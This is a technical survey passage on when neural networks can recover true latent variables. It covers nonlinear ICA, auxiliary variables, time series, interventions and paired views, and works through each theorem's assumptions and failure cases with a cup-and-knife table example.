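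Nelson and colleagues prove that two runs learn nearly the same latents, up to rotation, reflection and shift, if two conditions hold. The whole network must produce the same output in both runs, as an autoencoder does when it reconstructs its input as well as possible. The decoder must also be locally bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches or shrinks small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L. Once the latents are aligned, the remaining error is at most a constant times √(2L + L²). If L = 0, the decoder is a local isometry and the error is zero. The bound grows quickly with L, reaching 0.14 times the constant when the decoder distorts distances by up to 1% and 0.46 times the constant at 10%.

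This theorem assumes almost nothing about how the data arose. ICA on the learned latents can then reduce the rotation to a reordering with sign changes, though with a somewhat larger error. Nelson and colleagues tested this on pairs of independently trained networks by comparing ICA with the best rotation that a supervised fit could find. ICA achieved 25% of that rotation's improvement over merely reordering the coordinates for two small language models, 40% for two image classifiers, and up to 59% for autoencoders trained to fill in hidden parts of an image.

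Recovering the true latents requires more assumptions than reaching agreement does. The latents must be independent and non-Gaussian, the autoencoder must reconstruct its input perfectly, and the true mixing function must distort small distances by at most a fixed factor. For example, in images of a white square that can move and change size, moving a large square changes more pixels than moving a small one. The mixing function is therefore not a local isometry, but its distortion is bounded within a limited range of positions and sizes. Under these assumptions, the recovered latents are close to the true ones up to order and sign, with an error that grows with the distortion.

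They tested this recipe on four image data sets by training a plain autoencoder and applying ICA to its latents. Modularity, which is high when each learned coordinate encodes only one factor, rose from 0.39 to 0.65 on average, compared with 0.59 for β-VAE. On MPI3D, which contains photographs of a real robot set-up, the recipe scored 0.44 and β-TCVAE scored 0.51. Following an earlier protocol, they used labels to choose the best models, so these results show what is possible if someone can pick the right model, but they don't solve the selection problem from 2019.

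They also tried the recipe on microscope images of cells, where the effect of switching off a gene is hard to separate from differences between laboratory plates. A classifier had to recognise the altered cells on plates not used in training. Its AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose by 0.01 to 0.07 for the six genes. Almost two thirds of the gain came from whitening, the step that decorrelates and rescales the coordinates before ICA. The true latents are unknown here, so the test shows that the coordinates became more useful, but not that the method recovered the latents.

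An engineer can check whether two runs agree without using labels. If their coordinates differ by more than reordering and rescaling, at least one run has not found the true factors. If they agree, both could still be wrong in the same way. Nelson and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the bi-Lipschitz condition is difficult to test. One can estimate the decoder's distortion, but estimating the true mixing function's distortion would require the true latents.

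### Simple tasks as the assumption

*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) requires only that the mixing function be invertible, and it allows the latents to be dependent. Its guarantee relies on the network's preference for simple functions and on the tasks the network learns. Because computers store all numbers as bits, the paper models every latent and every observation as a string of ±1 bits. Any function of such bits can be written uniquely as a weighted sum of products of bits. The companion blog post, *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?*, gives the example max(x₁, x₂) = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂. The paper measures a function's complexity by its degree, the number of bits in its longest product, which is 2 in this example.

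In their setting, a network solves many tasks. It can compute each answer directly from the observation, or compute a shared representation first and get each answer from that. Among the solutions that get every answer right, the network learns the one with the lowest total degree. A shared representation can lower this total when there are many tasks, but never when there is only one. Even with many tasks, this doesn't yet determine which representation the network learns.

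Suppose z₁ = ±1 records whether the cup is on the left or right half of the table, and z₂ = ±1 does the same for the knife. An alternative representation keeps z₁ but replaces z₂ with the product z₁z₂, which is +1 when both objects are on the same side. The question "Which side is the knife on?" has degree 1 in the true bits and degree 2 in the alternative ones, since z₂ = z₁ · (z₁z₂). The question "Are they on the same side?" has degree 2 in the true bits and degree 1 in the alternative ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the tasks are a uniform sample of all possible functions, these differences cancel, and every representation that keeps all the information is equally complex on average. If functions of low degree in the true latents are even slightly more common than in a uniform sample, the true latents have the lowest average complexity. As the number of tasks grows, the network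 then recovers every latent bit up to order and negation.

For individual bits, this is as good as a signed permutation, but a position is a string of bits. If the cup and the knife each have an 8-bit position, the network holds 16 bits in an unknown order, some of them flipped, with no indication of which belong to the cup or which are most significant. There are finitely many possible arrangements, and if the bits are independent and balanced, about 15 random labelled frames would almost always be enough to identify the right one.

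The learner is also not unsupervised in the sense of the 2019 experiment, because the tasks carry information about the latents. The theorem requires some tasks of degree 1, whose answers can be the latent bits themselves, though such tasks may be extremely rare. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this requirement as a limitation and conjecture that in many settings the theorem holds without it. They also show that the architecture matters, because the simplest solution can mix the latents if the network's building blocks make some products of bits easier to compute than single bits. Their experiments, on polynomials and moving objects, test whether networks predict well outside the range of their training data, and do not measure whether the networks recover latents.

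In effect, the true latents of this theorem are the variables in which the training tasks are simple. If most tasks required determining whether the cup and the knife were on the same side, the same network would learn the rival bits. An engineer who knows the tasks can compute how simple they are in the learned bits, but she can't compute how simple they are in the true bits without already knowing those bits.

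## Recovery from time series and changing conditions

The impossibility theorem treats a data set as an unordered collection of frames. A video of the table also shows the order of the frames and the conditions under which they were filmed, and this information can be enough to separate latent variables that single frames leave mixed.

Take a linear case that single frames cannot solve. The cup's position z₁ and the knife's position z₂ are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and a sensor records the 45-degree mixture x₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and x₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2. The recordings form a round cloud, so no direction stands out. Now suppose that the cup drifts slowly while the knife moves about more. The correlation between an object's position in one frame and its position in the frame before, its lag correlation, is 0.9 for the cup and 0.5 for the knife. The covariance matrix between x in one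 frame and x in the frame before is then

[[0.7, 0.2], [0.2, 0.7]].

Its eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (−1, 1), with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. Projecting x onto them gives z₁ and z₂, up to order and sign, even though both latents are Gaussian.

If both lag correlations were 0.7, the matrix would be 0.7 times the identity. Every direction would then be an eigenvector, and the order of the frames would not help identify the axes. Nearly equal correlations are also a problem in practice. Suppose a finite recording shows, by chance, a lag correlation of 0.01 between the cup and the knife. This error turns the estimated axes by 1.4 degrees if the two lag correlations are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 22.5 degrees if they are 0.71 and 0.69.

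When the mixing function is nonlinear, covariances are not enough to identify the latent variables, but changes in the latent distribution still help. The mixing function stays the same as that distribution changes, so a false solution must use a single map h that fits every condition. Each new condition can rule out some of the maps that fitted the earlier ones.

### Learning to tell time segments apart

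Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a training method. They cut a recording into numbered segments and train a neural network to predict which segment a single frame came from. This requires no manual labeling, because each frame's segment number follows from its position in time. After training, they discard the classifier and keep the network's last hidden layer f(x) as the representation.

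An optimal classifier has to compute how much more probable a frame is in one segment than in another. The density of a frame x = g(z) is the density of its latents z times a factor for how much g stretches or squeezes space at that point. This factor is the same in every segment, so it cancels:

log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x) = log p_τ(z) − log p₁(z).

The frames determine the left side, and the right side does not involve the camera at all.

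Suppose that on Monday both positions have variance 1, and on Tuesday the cup's variance is 4 and the knife's is 2. The log-ratio is then 0.375z₁² + 0.25z₂² plus a constant, and every model that fits both days must give each frame the same value of it. False solutions remain, because we can slide every point along its ellipse, 0.375z₁² + 0.25z₂² = constant, at a suitable speed for each place on the ellipse, without changing the distribution on either day. (The rotating rings of the second section did the same with circles.) If the variances on Wednesday are 2 and 4, there is a second combination, 0.25z₁² + 0.375z₂², and the two together fix z₁² and z₂². But if they are 1.6 and 4/3, the new combination is half of Tuesday's, and the third day adds no information.

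Hyvärinen and Morioka's theorem generalises this. They assume that the latents are independent and that, in segment τ, latent i has log-density λᵢ(τ)q(zᵢ) plus a constant. Here q is a fixed function such as −z²/2. If the matrix of differences λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1) has rank n, the number of latents, then q(z) = A f(x) + d for some invertible matrix A and vector d. Linear ICA can remove A, because the q(zᵢ) are independent within a segment and cannot be Gaussian. This recovers q(zᵢ) rather than zᵢ, so the sign of zᵢ remains unknown when q is a square. If q is a strictly monotonic function of |z|, the sign can be recovered too, because g is invertible, and the remaining ambiguity is component-wise. Hyvärinen and Morioka warn that the procedure used to prove this last result may be very hard to carry out.

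The rank condition fails if the two objects always share the same variance, for example because people move everything more on busy days. Every segment's density then depends only on z₁² + z₂², so a rotation can't be detected from a recording of any length. The failure is milder when one latent's distribution never changes, because a version of the method with fewer features recovers all the latents except that one.

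In simulations with 20 latents, time-contrastive learning recovered q(z) reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures on which the three comparison methods failed, though its accuracy dropped as the mixing network got deeper. Hyvärinen and Morioka also trained it on magnetic recordings of brain activity from nine resting volunteers. A simple classifier then identified which kind of stimulation, if any, a volunteer was receiving, and it was more accurate with the learned features than with features from other methods. The true sources in the brain recordings are unknown, so only the simulations test recovery.

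### The theorem with an auxiliary variable

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, replaced the segment number with any observed variable u, such as a class label, the previous frame or the reading of a second sensor. Their central assumption is that the latents are independent once u is fixed, p(z | u) = ∏ pᵢ(zᵢ | u), and that each factor has the form

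pᵢ(zᵢ | u) = [Qᵢ(zᵢ)/Zᵢ(u)] · exp(Tᵢ₁(zᵢ)λᵢ₁(u) + … + Tᵢₖ(zᵢ)λᵢₖ(u)).

The k functions Tᵢⱼ are the statistics of latent i, and u affects that latent's distribution only through their weights λᵢⱼ. A Gaussian whose mean and variance both change has k = 2, with statistics z and z². If only its variance changes, k = 1.

The theorem requires nk + 1 values of u, written u₀ to u_nk, for which the nk vectors λ(u_l) − λ(u₀) are linearly independent. Researchers call this kind of requirement sufficient variability. Two latents with changing variances need three conditions, as in the example of the three days. If their means also change, they need five, and ten such latents need 21. The mixing function must also be injective, and the statistics must be differentiable and not redundant.

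The proof compares two models that give the same distribution of x for every u.

1. If the observations contain additive noise, a Fourier transform removes it from both sides, so the noise-free distributions must also agree.
2. Take logarithms and subtract the equation for u₀ from the others. Everything that depends only on x cancels, including the stretching factors of both mixing functions.
3. The nk remaining equations read LᵀT(z) = L̃ᵀT̃(z̃) + b, where the columns of L are the vectors λ(u_l) − λ(u₀) and the tildes mark the second model.
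4. L is invertible by assumption, so T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c, and a further argument shows that A is invertible.

The two models therefore agree up to a matrix that acts on the statistics. Under a few smoothness conditions, Khemakhem and colleagues also remove the mixing if k is at least 2, or if k = 1 and the statistic is not monotonic, which leaves only a component-wise ambiguity.

The three days show why a non-monotonic statistic helps. By step 4, the rival's first coordinate satisfies z̃₁² = az₁² + bz₂² + c. A square is never negative and the positions can take any value, so a, b and c cannot be negative. The points where z̃₁ = 0 must form a curve that separates the points where z̃₁ is positive from those where it is negative, but if a and b were both positive, the right side would be zero at one point at most. So either a or b is zero, and z̃₁ depends on a single latent.

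If the positions are Gaussian and only their means change from day to day, the statistic is z itself and this argument does not apply. Rotating the latents and each day's means by the same angle gives the same frames. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the matrix then cannot be reduced to a reordering. As in the first section, a linear ambiguity like this does little harm to the 20-centimetre rule when both objects are on one edge. When u has no effect on the latents, the impossibility theorem applies.

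In a simulation with five latents and 40 segments, the method, called iVAE, reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two of its disentangling variants failed to recover the latents. In a second simulation, one observed variable was enough to tell the segments apart, so the classifier used in time-contrastive learning became accurate without separating the latents. iVAE, which fits the whole distribution of the data, did not have this problem.

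These results depend on conditions that no one can fully check in practice. According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), the guarantee holds for a trained iVAE only with infinite data, an infinitely flexible model, an encoder family that contains the true posterior, and training that reaches the global maximum of the objective. Khemakhem and colleagues also withdrew their claim that the theorem covers discrete observations, after they found an error in the proof.

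Two models can agree on every observed condition and disagree on a new one. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these identifiability proofs rely on the log-ratio between conditions, and uses it to study new conditions. In the table example, an identified encoder would still locate the cup on Sunday, a day not in the training data, if the camera is the same and the cup stays within a familiar range. But the frames from Monday to Wednesday don't determine how far the cup will move on Sunday unless the model class relates the days to one another.

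### Latents that influence one another

The assumption that the positions are independent given the day fails if people lay the knife beside the cup. With time series, we can make a weaker assumption, that the latents at time t are independent of one another given the latents at time t − 1. The cup's position in one frame may then affect the knife's position in the next.

*Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2022) proves a theorem of this kind for its method, TDRL, in which the previous latents take the role of u. For each latent k, let η_k be the log-density of z_{k,t} given all the latents at t − 1. Each latent has two vectors, one containing the derivatives of ∂η_k/∂z_{k,t} with respect to each previous latent, and the other the same derivatives of ∂²η_k/∂z_{k,t}². For n latents, the theorem requires the resulting 2n vectors to be linearly independent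 as functions of the previous state. Roughly, the past has to change the spread or shape of each latent's distribution as well as its centre, and in a different way for each latent. The latents are then component-wise identifiable. The arrows between them can also be recovered if the model includes every common cause, because transforming each latent separately does not change which variables are conditionally independent.

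The condition fails if the latents have no dependence over time, because all the vectors are zero. It also fails if each latent is a function of the past plus Gaussian noise with constant variance, because the second vector is zero for every latent.

This second failure did not arise in the example with lag correlations 0.9 and 0.5, although its latents were Gaussian, because that example assumed that the cup and the knife do not affect each other. If the two latents are rescaled so that their noise has the same variance, then rotated by 45 degrees, the noise terms of the rotated coordinates are still independent. Each rotated coordinate keeps 0.7 of its own last value and takes 0.2 of the other's. In the earlier example, the 0.2 was evidence of mixing. If latents may influence each other, the 0.2 could instead be a causal effect, so the rotated model is a valid alternative, even though its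 graph has two false arrows.

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Temporally Causal Latent Processes from General Temporal Data*, had already given two ways around this for an earlier method, LEAP. The first allows almost any smooth transition function, but the noise distributions must change in sufficiently different ways across 2n + 1 observed regimes, such as days, where n is the number of latents. The second needs no regimes, but it assumes linear transitions with a full-rank matrix and noise with density proportional to exp(−λ|ε|^α) for α below 2, which excludes Gaussian noise (α = 2). Neither LEAP nor TDRL allows effects within a single time step. A camera that takes one picture a minute would miss the moment between laying down the cup and laying down the knife, so the two positions would appear to change together.

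CITRIS, a method by Phillip Lippe and colleagues (2022), uses stronger evidence. According to Yao, Chen and Zhang, it needs no particular form for the transitions or the noise, but it needs active interventions. The learner must also know which variables the interventions target at every step. Suppose a robot arm sometimes moves the cup and logs "cup" each time. In the rotated coordinates, moving the cup changes both mechanisms, so a model that allows the entry "cup" to alter only one group of coordinates cannot use the rotation.

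CITRIS assigns a group of learned coordinates to each variable, so a variable may have several dimensions. This gives a form of block identifiability. The guarantee covers only the part of a variable that the interventions affect, which Lippe and colleagues call its minimal causal variable. If the arm always moves both objects together, the log contains no information for separating them. If the arm never touches the knife, the knife's position ends up in a leftover group with everything else that the interventions do not affect.

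### A criterion for gradual change

It is hard to check whether 2n derivative vectors are linearly independent when the latents are unknown. *TRACE* (Fan, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) uses a more concrete model, in which the next latent state is σ(Wz) plus noise. Here z is the current state, W is a matrix of causal strengths, and σ is a fixed nonlinearity applied to each coordinate. The system has K basic mechanisms, each with its own matrix, and at any moment it follows a weighted average of them. For example, a car turning a corner shifts gradually from one way of driving to another. Training uses labelled recordings of each basic mechanism by itself.

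Fan and colleagues require that, for every latent, the corresponding rows of the K − 1 differences W⁽ᵏ⁾ − W⁽⁰⁾ be linearly independent. K can therefore be at most one more than the number of latents, so at most three for the cup and the knife. They claim that this condition implies sufficient variability and hence component-wise recovery.

The proof of that step fails because it assumes Gaussian noise of the same size under every mechanism, which the paper's appendix lists as an exception. In that case, the rotation described above works for all the mechanisms at once, however different their matrices are, because it leaves the noise terms independent. The simulations do not meet the criterion either, because each mechanism differs from the baseline in a single arrow, so most of the rows are zero.

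Yet the method reached an MCC of 0.96 for eight latents in these simulations, against 0.89 for TDRL and 0.53 for iVAE. Something else in the training must favour the true axes, perhaps the separate noise that the encoder adds to each coordinate. Simon and colleagues found that this noise matters in ordinary variational autoencoders.

When Fan and colleagues reduced the size of the differences between mechanisms from 0.7 to 0.1, the MCC fell from 0.990 to 0.934. Increasing the noise lowered it more, from 0.996 to 0.703 over the range they tried.

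TRACE also estimates the weights of the average at each moment, and this part is better supported. For each mechanism, it measures the shift in the average learned state from the baseline, and these shifts form the columns of a matrix. The smallest singular value of this matrix is close to zero when some mechanisms are too alike to distinguish. The error bound on the weights grows as this value shrinks, and Fan and colleagues suggest checking the value before deployment. On drone footage of a turning vehicle, the estimated weight had a correlation of 0.96 with a stand-in for the true weight computed from the vehicle's direction, compared with 0.24 for a method that assumes sudden switches.

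Rotating the latents leaves the singular values unchanged, so a good value does not show that the coordinates are the true ones. In one simulation, the MCC was only 0.849, but the estimated weights had a correlation of 0.996 with the true ones. An engineer could use TRACE to detect that people are gradually changing how they lay the table and still not know which latent coordinate represents the cup.

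### Task-relevant latents in world models

Recent work on world models often aims to recover only some of the latents. For example, a robot clearing a table needs to know about the cup and its own arm but can ignore the wallpaper.

*Back to Parsimonious Latents* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, TC-WM, built on a frozen image network. TC-WM compresses the network's features into a short latent vector and learns to predict the next vector from the robot's actions. A contrastive loss ties one block of the vector to proprioception, the robot's readings of its joints and gripper.

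The theorem shows that the latent vector as a whole is identifiable up to an arbitrary smooth invertible map, and that the block tied to proprioception is identifiable more precisely, up to a matrix multiplication and a shift. It assumes that different latent states lead to distinguishable futures and to different image features, and that training has made the contrastive loss small enough. For example, if whether a cup was full or empty never affected a later frame, the model could not reliably represent the difference.

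The stronger guarantee covers quantities that the robot already measures, so proprioception in effect supplies the labels. Fu and colleagues argue that the contrastive loss creates the necessary variability by pushing apart the latents of different physical states. It can do so only for states that occur in the recordings, so a joint that never moves provides no variability. The positions of the cup and the knife are not joint readings, so only the weaker guarantee applies to them. A model that meets every assumption could still mix these positions in any invertible way, and the 20-centimetre rule would be no easier to check.

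In *Provably Learning Task-Relevant World Representation*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues need no proprioception, interventions or assumptions about the form of the distributions. They first prove that the learner can work out which time steps belong to which task, even when tasks interrupt one another. Within each time step, a sparsity penalty then separates the latents that matter for a task from those that do not. The guarantee applies to groups of latents, so if every task in the recordings involves both the cup and the knife, the method separates them from the wallpaper but not from each other.

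## Recovery from several views of the same scene

Suppose someone photographs a cup on a table, slides the cup along the table's edge, and photographs it again with everything else unchanged. If a learned coordinate has the same value in both pictures of every pair made this way, it cannot depend on the cup's position. The learner only needs to know which pictures are paired, not where the cup is in each one. Researchers call this kind of pairing information weak supervision.

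These pairs, in which only the cup moves, exclude the rival latents from the 45-degree example, where moving the cup changed both coordinates. But they don't exclude the coordinates (c + k, k), where c is the cup's position and k the knife's, because moving the cup changes only the first coordinate. The pairs therefore isolate the knife's position, but the cup's coordinate can still depend on it. Adding pairs in which only the knife moves would exclude this mixture.

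### Pairs in which unknown factors change

Most collections of picture pairs have no record of what changed. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) assumes that each pair keeps a random subset of the latents and redraws the rest. The learner knows how many latents changed, which is the same for every pair, but not which ones. The latents must be independent and share one continuous distribution, and the mixing function must be smooth and invertible. For every latent, there must also be some chance that it is the only one that two randomly chosen pairs both keep. Under these assumptions, every model of this form that fits the pairs recovers the latents component-wise.

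Suppose the table holds a cup, a knife, a plate and a lamp, and two of them move between the pictures in each pair. A candidate model must then have two coordinates that agree across each pair. When the cup and the knife stay in place, the agreeing coordinates cannot depend on the plate or the lamp, since moving either object would change them. When the cup and the plate stay in place, the agreeing coordinates cannot depend on the knife or the lamp. The proof shows that these two sets of learned coordinates must overlap in the same way as the sets of objects that stay in place. One learned coordinate therefore belongs to both sets and can depend only on the cup.

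Read literally, the condition on overlaps excludes the simplest case, in which only one of four or more latents changes, because any two such pairs of views share at least two unchanged latents. The conclusion still holds in that case, because if moving one object always changes exactly one learned coordinate, a coordinate that responded to two objects would leave another object without a coordinate of its own.

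In practice, the number of changed latents varies and is unknown. Locatello and colleagues adapted the β-VAE to estimate it. For each learned coordinate, the program measures the divergence between the encoder's distributions for the two pictures. If the divergence is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest divergences, the program treats the coordinate as shared and replaces both distributions with their average. On a disentanglement score from 0 to 100%, the better of their two variants had a median of 95% on Shapes3D, compared with 71% for the best unsupervised method. On the robot photographs of MPI3D, the figures were 40% and 29%, so recovery from real pictures was still far from complete. The method worked best when only one factor changed.

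Pairs also helped with the selection problem from the 2019 experiments. Models with better disentanglement scores had lower reconstruction error on pairs, so the researchers could choose among their models without using labels.

### Content and style

Independence is a strong requirement for a table where people lay the knife beside the cup, because the positions of the two objects are related. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) drops this requirement but proves a coarser result. It divides the latents into content, which is the same in both pictures of every pair, and style, which may change and may depend on the content. Every style latent must change in some pairs, though not necessarily on its own. This setting describes data augmentation, the common practice of making the second picture by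 cropping, recolouring or rotating the first.

The encoder f maps each picture to a point in a unit cube with one dimension per content latent, and training minimises

E‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖² − H(f(x)),

where x and x̃ are the two pictures and H is the entropy, which is largest when the outputs spread evenly over the cube. With the alignment term alone, an encoder that gave every picture the same output would be perfect. The entropy term rules this out.

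The proof has three steps.

1. Both terms can reach their best values together. Applying the Darmois construction from the second section to the content gives a function that depends only on the content and is uniform over the cube. Every optimal encoder must therefore agree exactly across pairs and have uniform outputs.
2. Suppose an optimal encoder depended on the style at some point. Because it is smooth, it would do so in a whole region around that point, and pairs whose style changes within this region would disagree. So it depends on the content alone.
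3. If the map from content to output folded or flattened the content space, outputs would pile up there and would not be uniform. So the map is invertible.

The content is therefore block identifiable. If only the cup moves between pictures, the learned vector determines the positions of the knife and the plate, but each number in it may depend on both.

In simulations with five content and five style latents, a nonlinear regression on the learned vector predicted the content with an R² of at least 0.98. It predicted the style with an R² of 0.07 when content and style were independent, and 0.80 when the content influenced the style. An R² of 0.80 is possible even if the vector contains only content, just as the cup's position predicts the knife's if the knife usually lies beside the cup. This makes the check on outside latents from the first section hard to interpret when the latents depend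 on one another.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also tried common augmentations on computer-generated images of seven classes of object. An object's class is content in theory, because cropping doesn't change it. But an encoder trained with small crops alone scored 1.00 on background colour and only 0.14 on class. Colour survives cropping, so it is a shortcut. When the training also distorted colours, the score for class rose to 1.00. The researchers conclude that class was then the only content, but the same encoder also predicted the spotlight's position with an R² of 0.93. Its output had eight dimensions, and their simulations show that an encoder with more dimensions than content latents encodes style in the extra ones.

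The choice of augmentations therefore determines what counts as content, and the researchers advise particular care in safety-critical fields such as medical imaging. Cropping a photograph of the table shifts the cup within the picture, so an encoder that learns to ignore such shifts discards the positions needed to apply the 20-centimetre rule.

### Cameras that see different parts of the table

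In the work described so far, both views depend on every latent. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, allow any number of simultaneous views, each of which may depend on only some of the latents. One of their examples is a patient's X-ray, MRI scan and blood test. The latents may again influence one another. Each view must be an invertible function of the latents it depends on, and every combination of latent values must be possible.

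Under these conditions, the latents shared by any group of two or more views are block identifiable. If S_v is the set of latents that view v depends on, the learner recovers the latents in the intersection of these sets over the views in the group.

Suppose the left camera sees the cup and the knife, and the right camera sees the knife and the plate. The table shows what the learner recovers for two positions of a third, overhead camera.

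| Views compared | Top camera sees cup and plate | Top camera sees all three objects |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right | Knife | Knife |
| Left and top | Cup | Cup and knife, possibly mixed |
| Right and top | Plate | Knife and plate, possibly mixed |
| All three | Nothing | Knife |

In the middle column, each object is the only one that some pair of cameras both see, so the three positions are component-wise identifiable, even if people always lay the knife beside the cup. In the right-hand column, the top camera sees more but the guarantee is weaker, because no two cameras have only the cup in common. A coordinate for the cup could then depend partly on the knife's position.

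Training separate encoders for every group of cameras would be expensive, so the main theorem uses one encoder per camera. For each group, a learned selector picks out the coordinates that must agree across its cameras, and a further term rewards selecting as many coordinates as possible, so the learner need not know the sizes of the intersections. The entropy term needs a change too. A uniform vector has independent coordinates, but the true positions of the cup and the knife are dependent, so maximising the entropy of the learned vector directly would conflict with separating them. Yao and colleagues instead maximise the entropy of a transformed copy, which still prevents the encoder from losing information. (A later section describes a test of this method on a physical light tunnel.)

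Each set S_v must contain exactly what view v depends on. If the plate casts a shadow into the left camera's picture, that picture depends on all three objects, and comparing it with the right camera's picture recovers the knife and plate as one block instead of the knife alone.

### Small changes as a ruler

A block guarantee allows any invertible distortion of the block, so distances in the learned coordinates may be meaningless. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, get a much finer result by assuming more about the pairs. They study contrastive training, in which the encoder f must pick out a picture's true partner x̃ from among M unrelated pictures x₁, …, x_M. The usual loss is the average of

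−log [ e^{f(x)·f(x̃)/τ} / (e^{f(x)·f(x̃)/τ} + Σᵢ e^{f(x)·f(xᵢ)/τ}) ],

where τ is a fixed constant and all the learned vectors have the same length.

Their main theorem assumes that the latent vectors are uniformly distributed on a sphere and that a picture with latents z has a partner with latents z̃ with probability density e^{κ z·z̃}/C. Partners are usually close together, and closer for larger κ, but every latent may change between them. If the mixing function is injective and f minimizes the loss in the limit of infinitely many unrelated pictures, then f recovers the latents up to an orthogonal transformation and one overall scale.

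In this limit, the loss becomes a cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners and the one that the encoder implies. It is smallest when the two are equal. With h = f∘g, this means

e^{κ z·z̃}/C = e^{h(z)·h(z̃)/τ}/C_h(z).

When z̃ = z, both dot products are squared lengths, which are the same everywhere on the sphere. Zimmermann and colleagues set the length of the learned vectors to √(τκ), which makes the two exponentials equal when z̃ = z, so the constants C and C_h(z) must also be equal. Then h(z)·h(z̃) = τκ z·z̃ for all z and z̃. This means h preserves every angle on the sphere, so it is a rotation or a reflection, up to scale.

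The typical size of a change provides a common measure of distance throughout the latent space. The pairs of von Kügelgen and colleagues provide no such measure for the content, because the content does not change. This explains why two theorems about nearly the same training method leave such different ambiguities.

A second version replaces the sphere with a box and the dot product with a distance. If the probability of a change depends on |Δc| + |Δk|, equally likely changes form a diamond, and only signed permutations preserve its shape, apart from scale. If it depends on Δc² + Δk² instead, they form a circle, which rotations also preserve. The theorem for the first case shows that the factors can be recovered up to order, sign and scale.

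In simulations with ten latents, the learned vector was close to a linear function of the true latents (R² of at least 98%), even when the assumed distributions were wrong. Separating the individual latents was harder, with an MCC between 44% and 60% when the encoder's outputs were unbounded and either the true or the assumed distribution of changes was Gaussian. With Gaussian changes, the MCC was above 99% when the outputs were confined to a box, probably because rotating a box moves its corners outside it. The R² dropped sharply when the latents varied less across the data set than between partners, because partners then looked no more alike than unrelated pictures.

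The assumption of a uniform distribution is the hardest to meet on a real table. If the cup and the knife lie along the same edge, they cannot overlap, so their possible pairs of positions form two separate triangles instead of a single box.

### Pairs before and after an intervention

None of these results recovers the causal graph. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, by Brehmer and colleagues, uses pictures taken before and after an unknown intervention, and claims the first guarantees in this setting for arbitrary unknown graphs. According to the 2023 paper by von Kügelgen and colleagues, the result identifies the whole latent causal model if the data include perfect interventions on each variable separately. The two pictures must be counterfactual versions of each other, with all random influences the same except the intervention.

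In the causal model from the first section, people lay the cup at c = u_c and the knife at k = c + 15 + u_k. Suppose u_c = 10 and u_k = 2, so the cup is at 10 and the knife at 27. If an intervention puts the cup at 20, the counterfactual picture has the knife at 37, because the same person with the same u_k lays it beside the cup. If an intervention instead puts the knife at −5, the cup stays at 10, just as if u_k had been −30. Each intervention is therefore equivalent to changing exactly one noise term.

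A learner that only required one coordinate to change would find the noise terms, which the first section described as a false solution. The perfect interventions rule this out because they place the knife without regard to the cup. In those pictures the knife's position is independent of the cup's, but its offset from the usual place is not. The learner can therefore look for a combination of the two noise terms that is independent of u_c after such an intervention. In the example, every such combination is an invertible function of the knife's position, so the remaining ambiguity is component-wise. The combination has to include u_c, which also shows that the cup influences the knife.

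Counterfactual pairs are hard to photograph. When somebody moves the cup on a real table, the knife stays at 27 instead of moving to 37. In the model, this means that u_c has changed from 10 to 20 and u_k from 2 to −8, so the ordinary pair from the start of this section is not a counterfactual pair. A simulator can produce counterfactual pairs by reusing its random numbers, but a person would have to lay the table twice with exactly the same small deviations.

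### One principle behind many theorems

In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao and colleagues argue that many of these theorems share one proof. They start from a group A of latents and a property of those latents that stays the same across some of the observations. For paired pictures, the property is the latents' values. For data from before and after an intervention, it can be their probability distribution, and for time series such as those of CITRIS, their distribution given the previous state. They also require that any function involving a latent outside A break the invariance.

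The learner then requires the coordinates that it selects for A to have the same invariance and to keep all the information about A. If these coordinates depended on a latent outside A, the invariance would fail, so they are a function of A alone. Because they lose no information about A, this function is invertible, and A is block identifiable. Yao and colleagues present 30 earlier results as special cases, including those on content and style and on partial views.

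The invariance need not be causal. In the simulated chain from the first section, Yao and colleagues gave the middle variable a new distribution but let the last variable keep following the middle one's old values, which no real intervention could do. The method relied only on the distributions of the first and last variables staying the same. They also applied the principle to videos of ants, training a classifier to recognise grooming so that researchers could estimate the effect of a chemical. A penalty that made the classifier's error similar across videos reduced the average bias of this estimate from 100% to 20% in one of the two test set-ups. The true latents are unknown there, so this result shows that the invariance was useful but cannot show that the method recovered them.

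Yao and colleagues say that the principle does not directly include proofs based on auxiliary variables, such as the one for iVAE. The framework of Yi and colleagues, which uses log-ratios between conditions, fits those proofs better. The orthogonal guarantee for contrastive training also does not follow from the block theorem, because it depends on the exact shape of the distribution of changes.

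Latents outside every invariant group are generally not identifiable, as in the example with coordinates (c + k, k). Yao and colleagues argue that they become identifiable if they are independent of the invariant group and the encoder loses no information. These conditions are not enough, because an encoder that stores c + k together with k also loses no information. Requiring the learned parts to be independent excludes c + k, but it isn't always enough either. Suppose the cup can be anywhere in a circular area, and its new position in each pair is random. A rival model can rotate this area by an angle that depends on the knife's position. The rotated position is still independent of the knife, and the model fits the pairs equally well.

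### What the designer must know about the pairs

Whoever collects the pictures must provide some information about what they share. In the framework of Yao and colleagues, the collector must know which observations share each invariant property, but need not know which latents are involved. The method of Locatello and colleagues requires less information. The learner infers what each pair of pictures shares, but it must be given the number of latents that changed.

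A shared latent must also have exactly the same value in both pictures. If the person who moves the cup always nudges the knife by a few millimetres, the knife's position is no longer content, and an ideal encoder would discard it.

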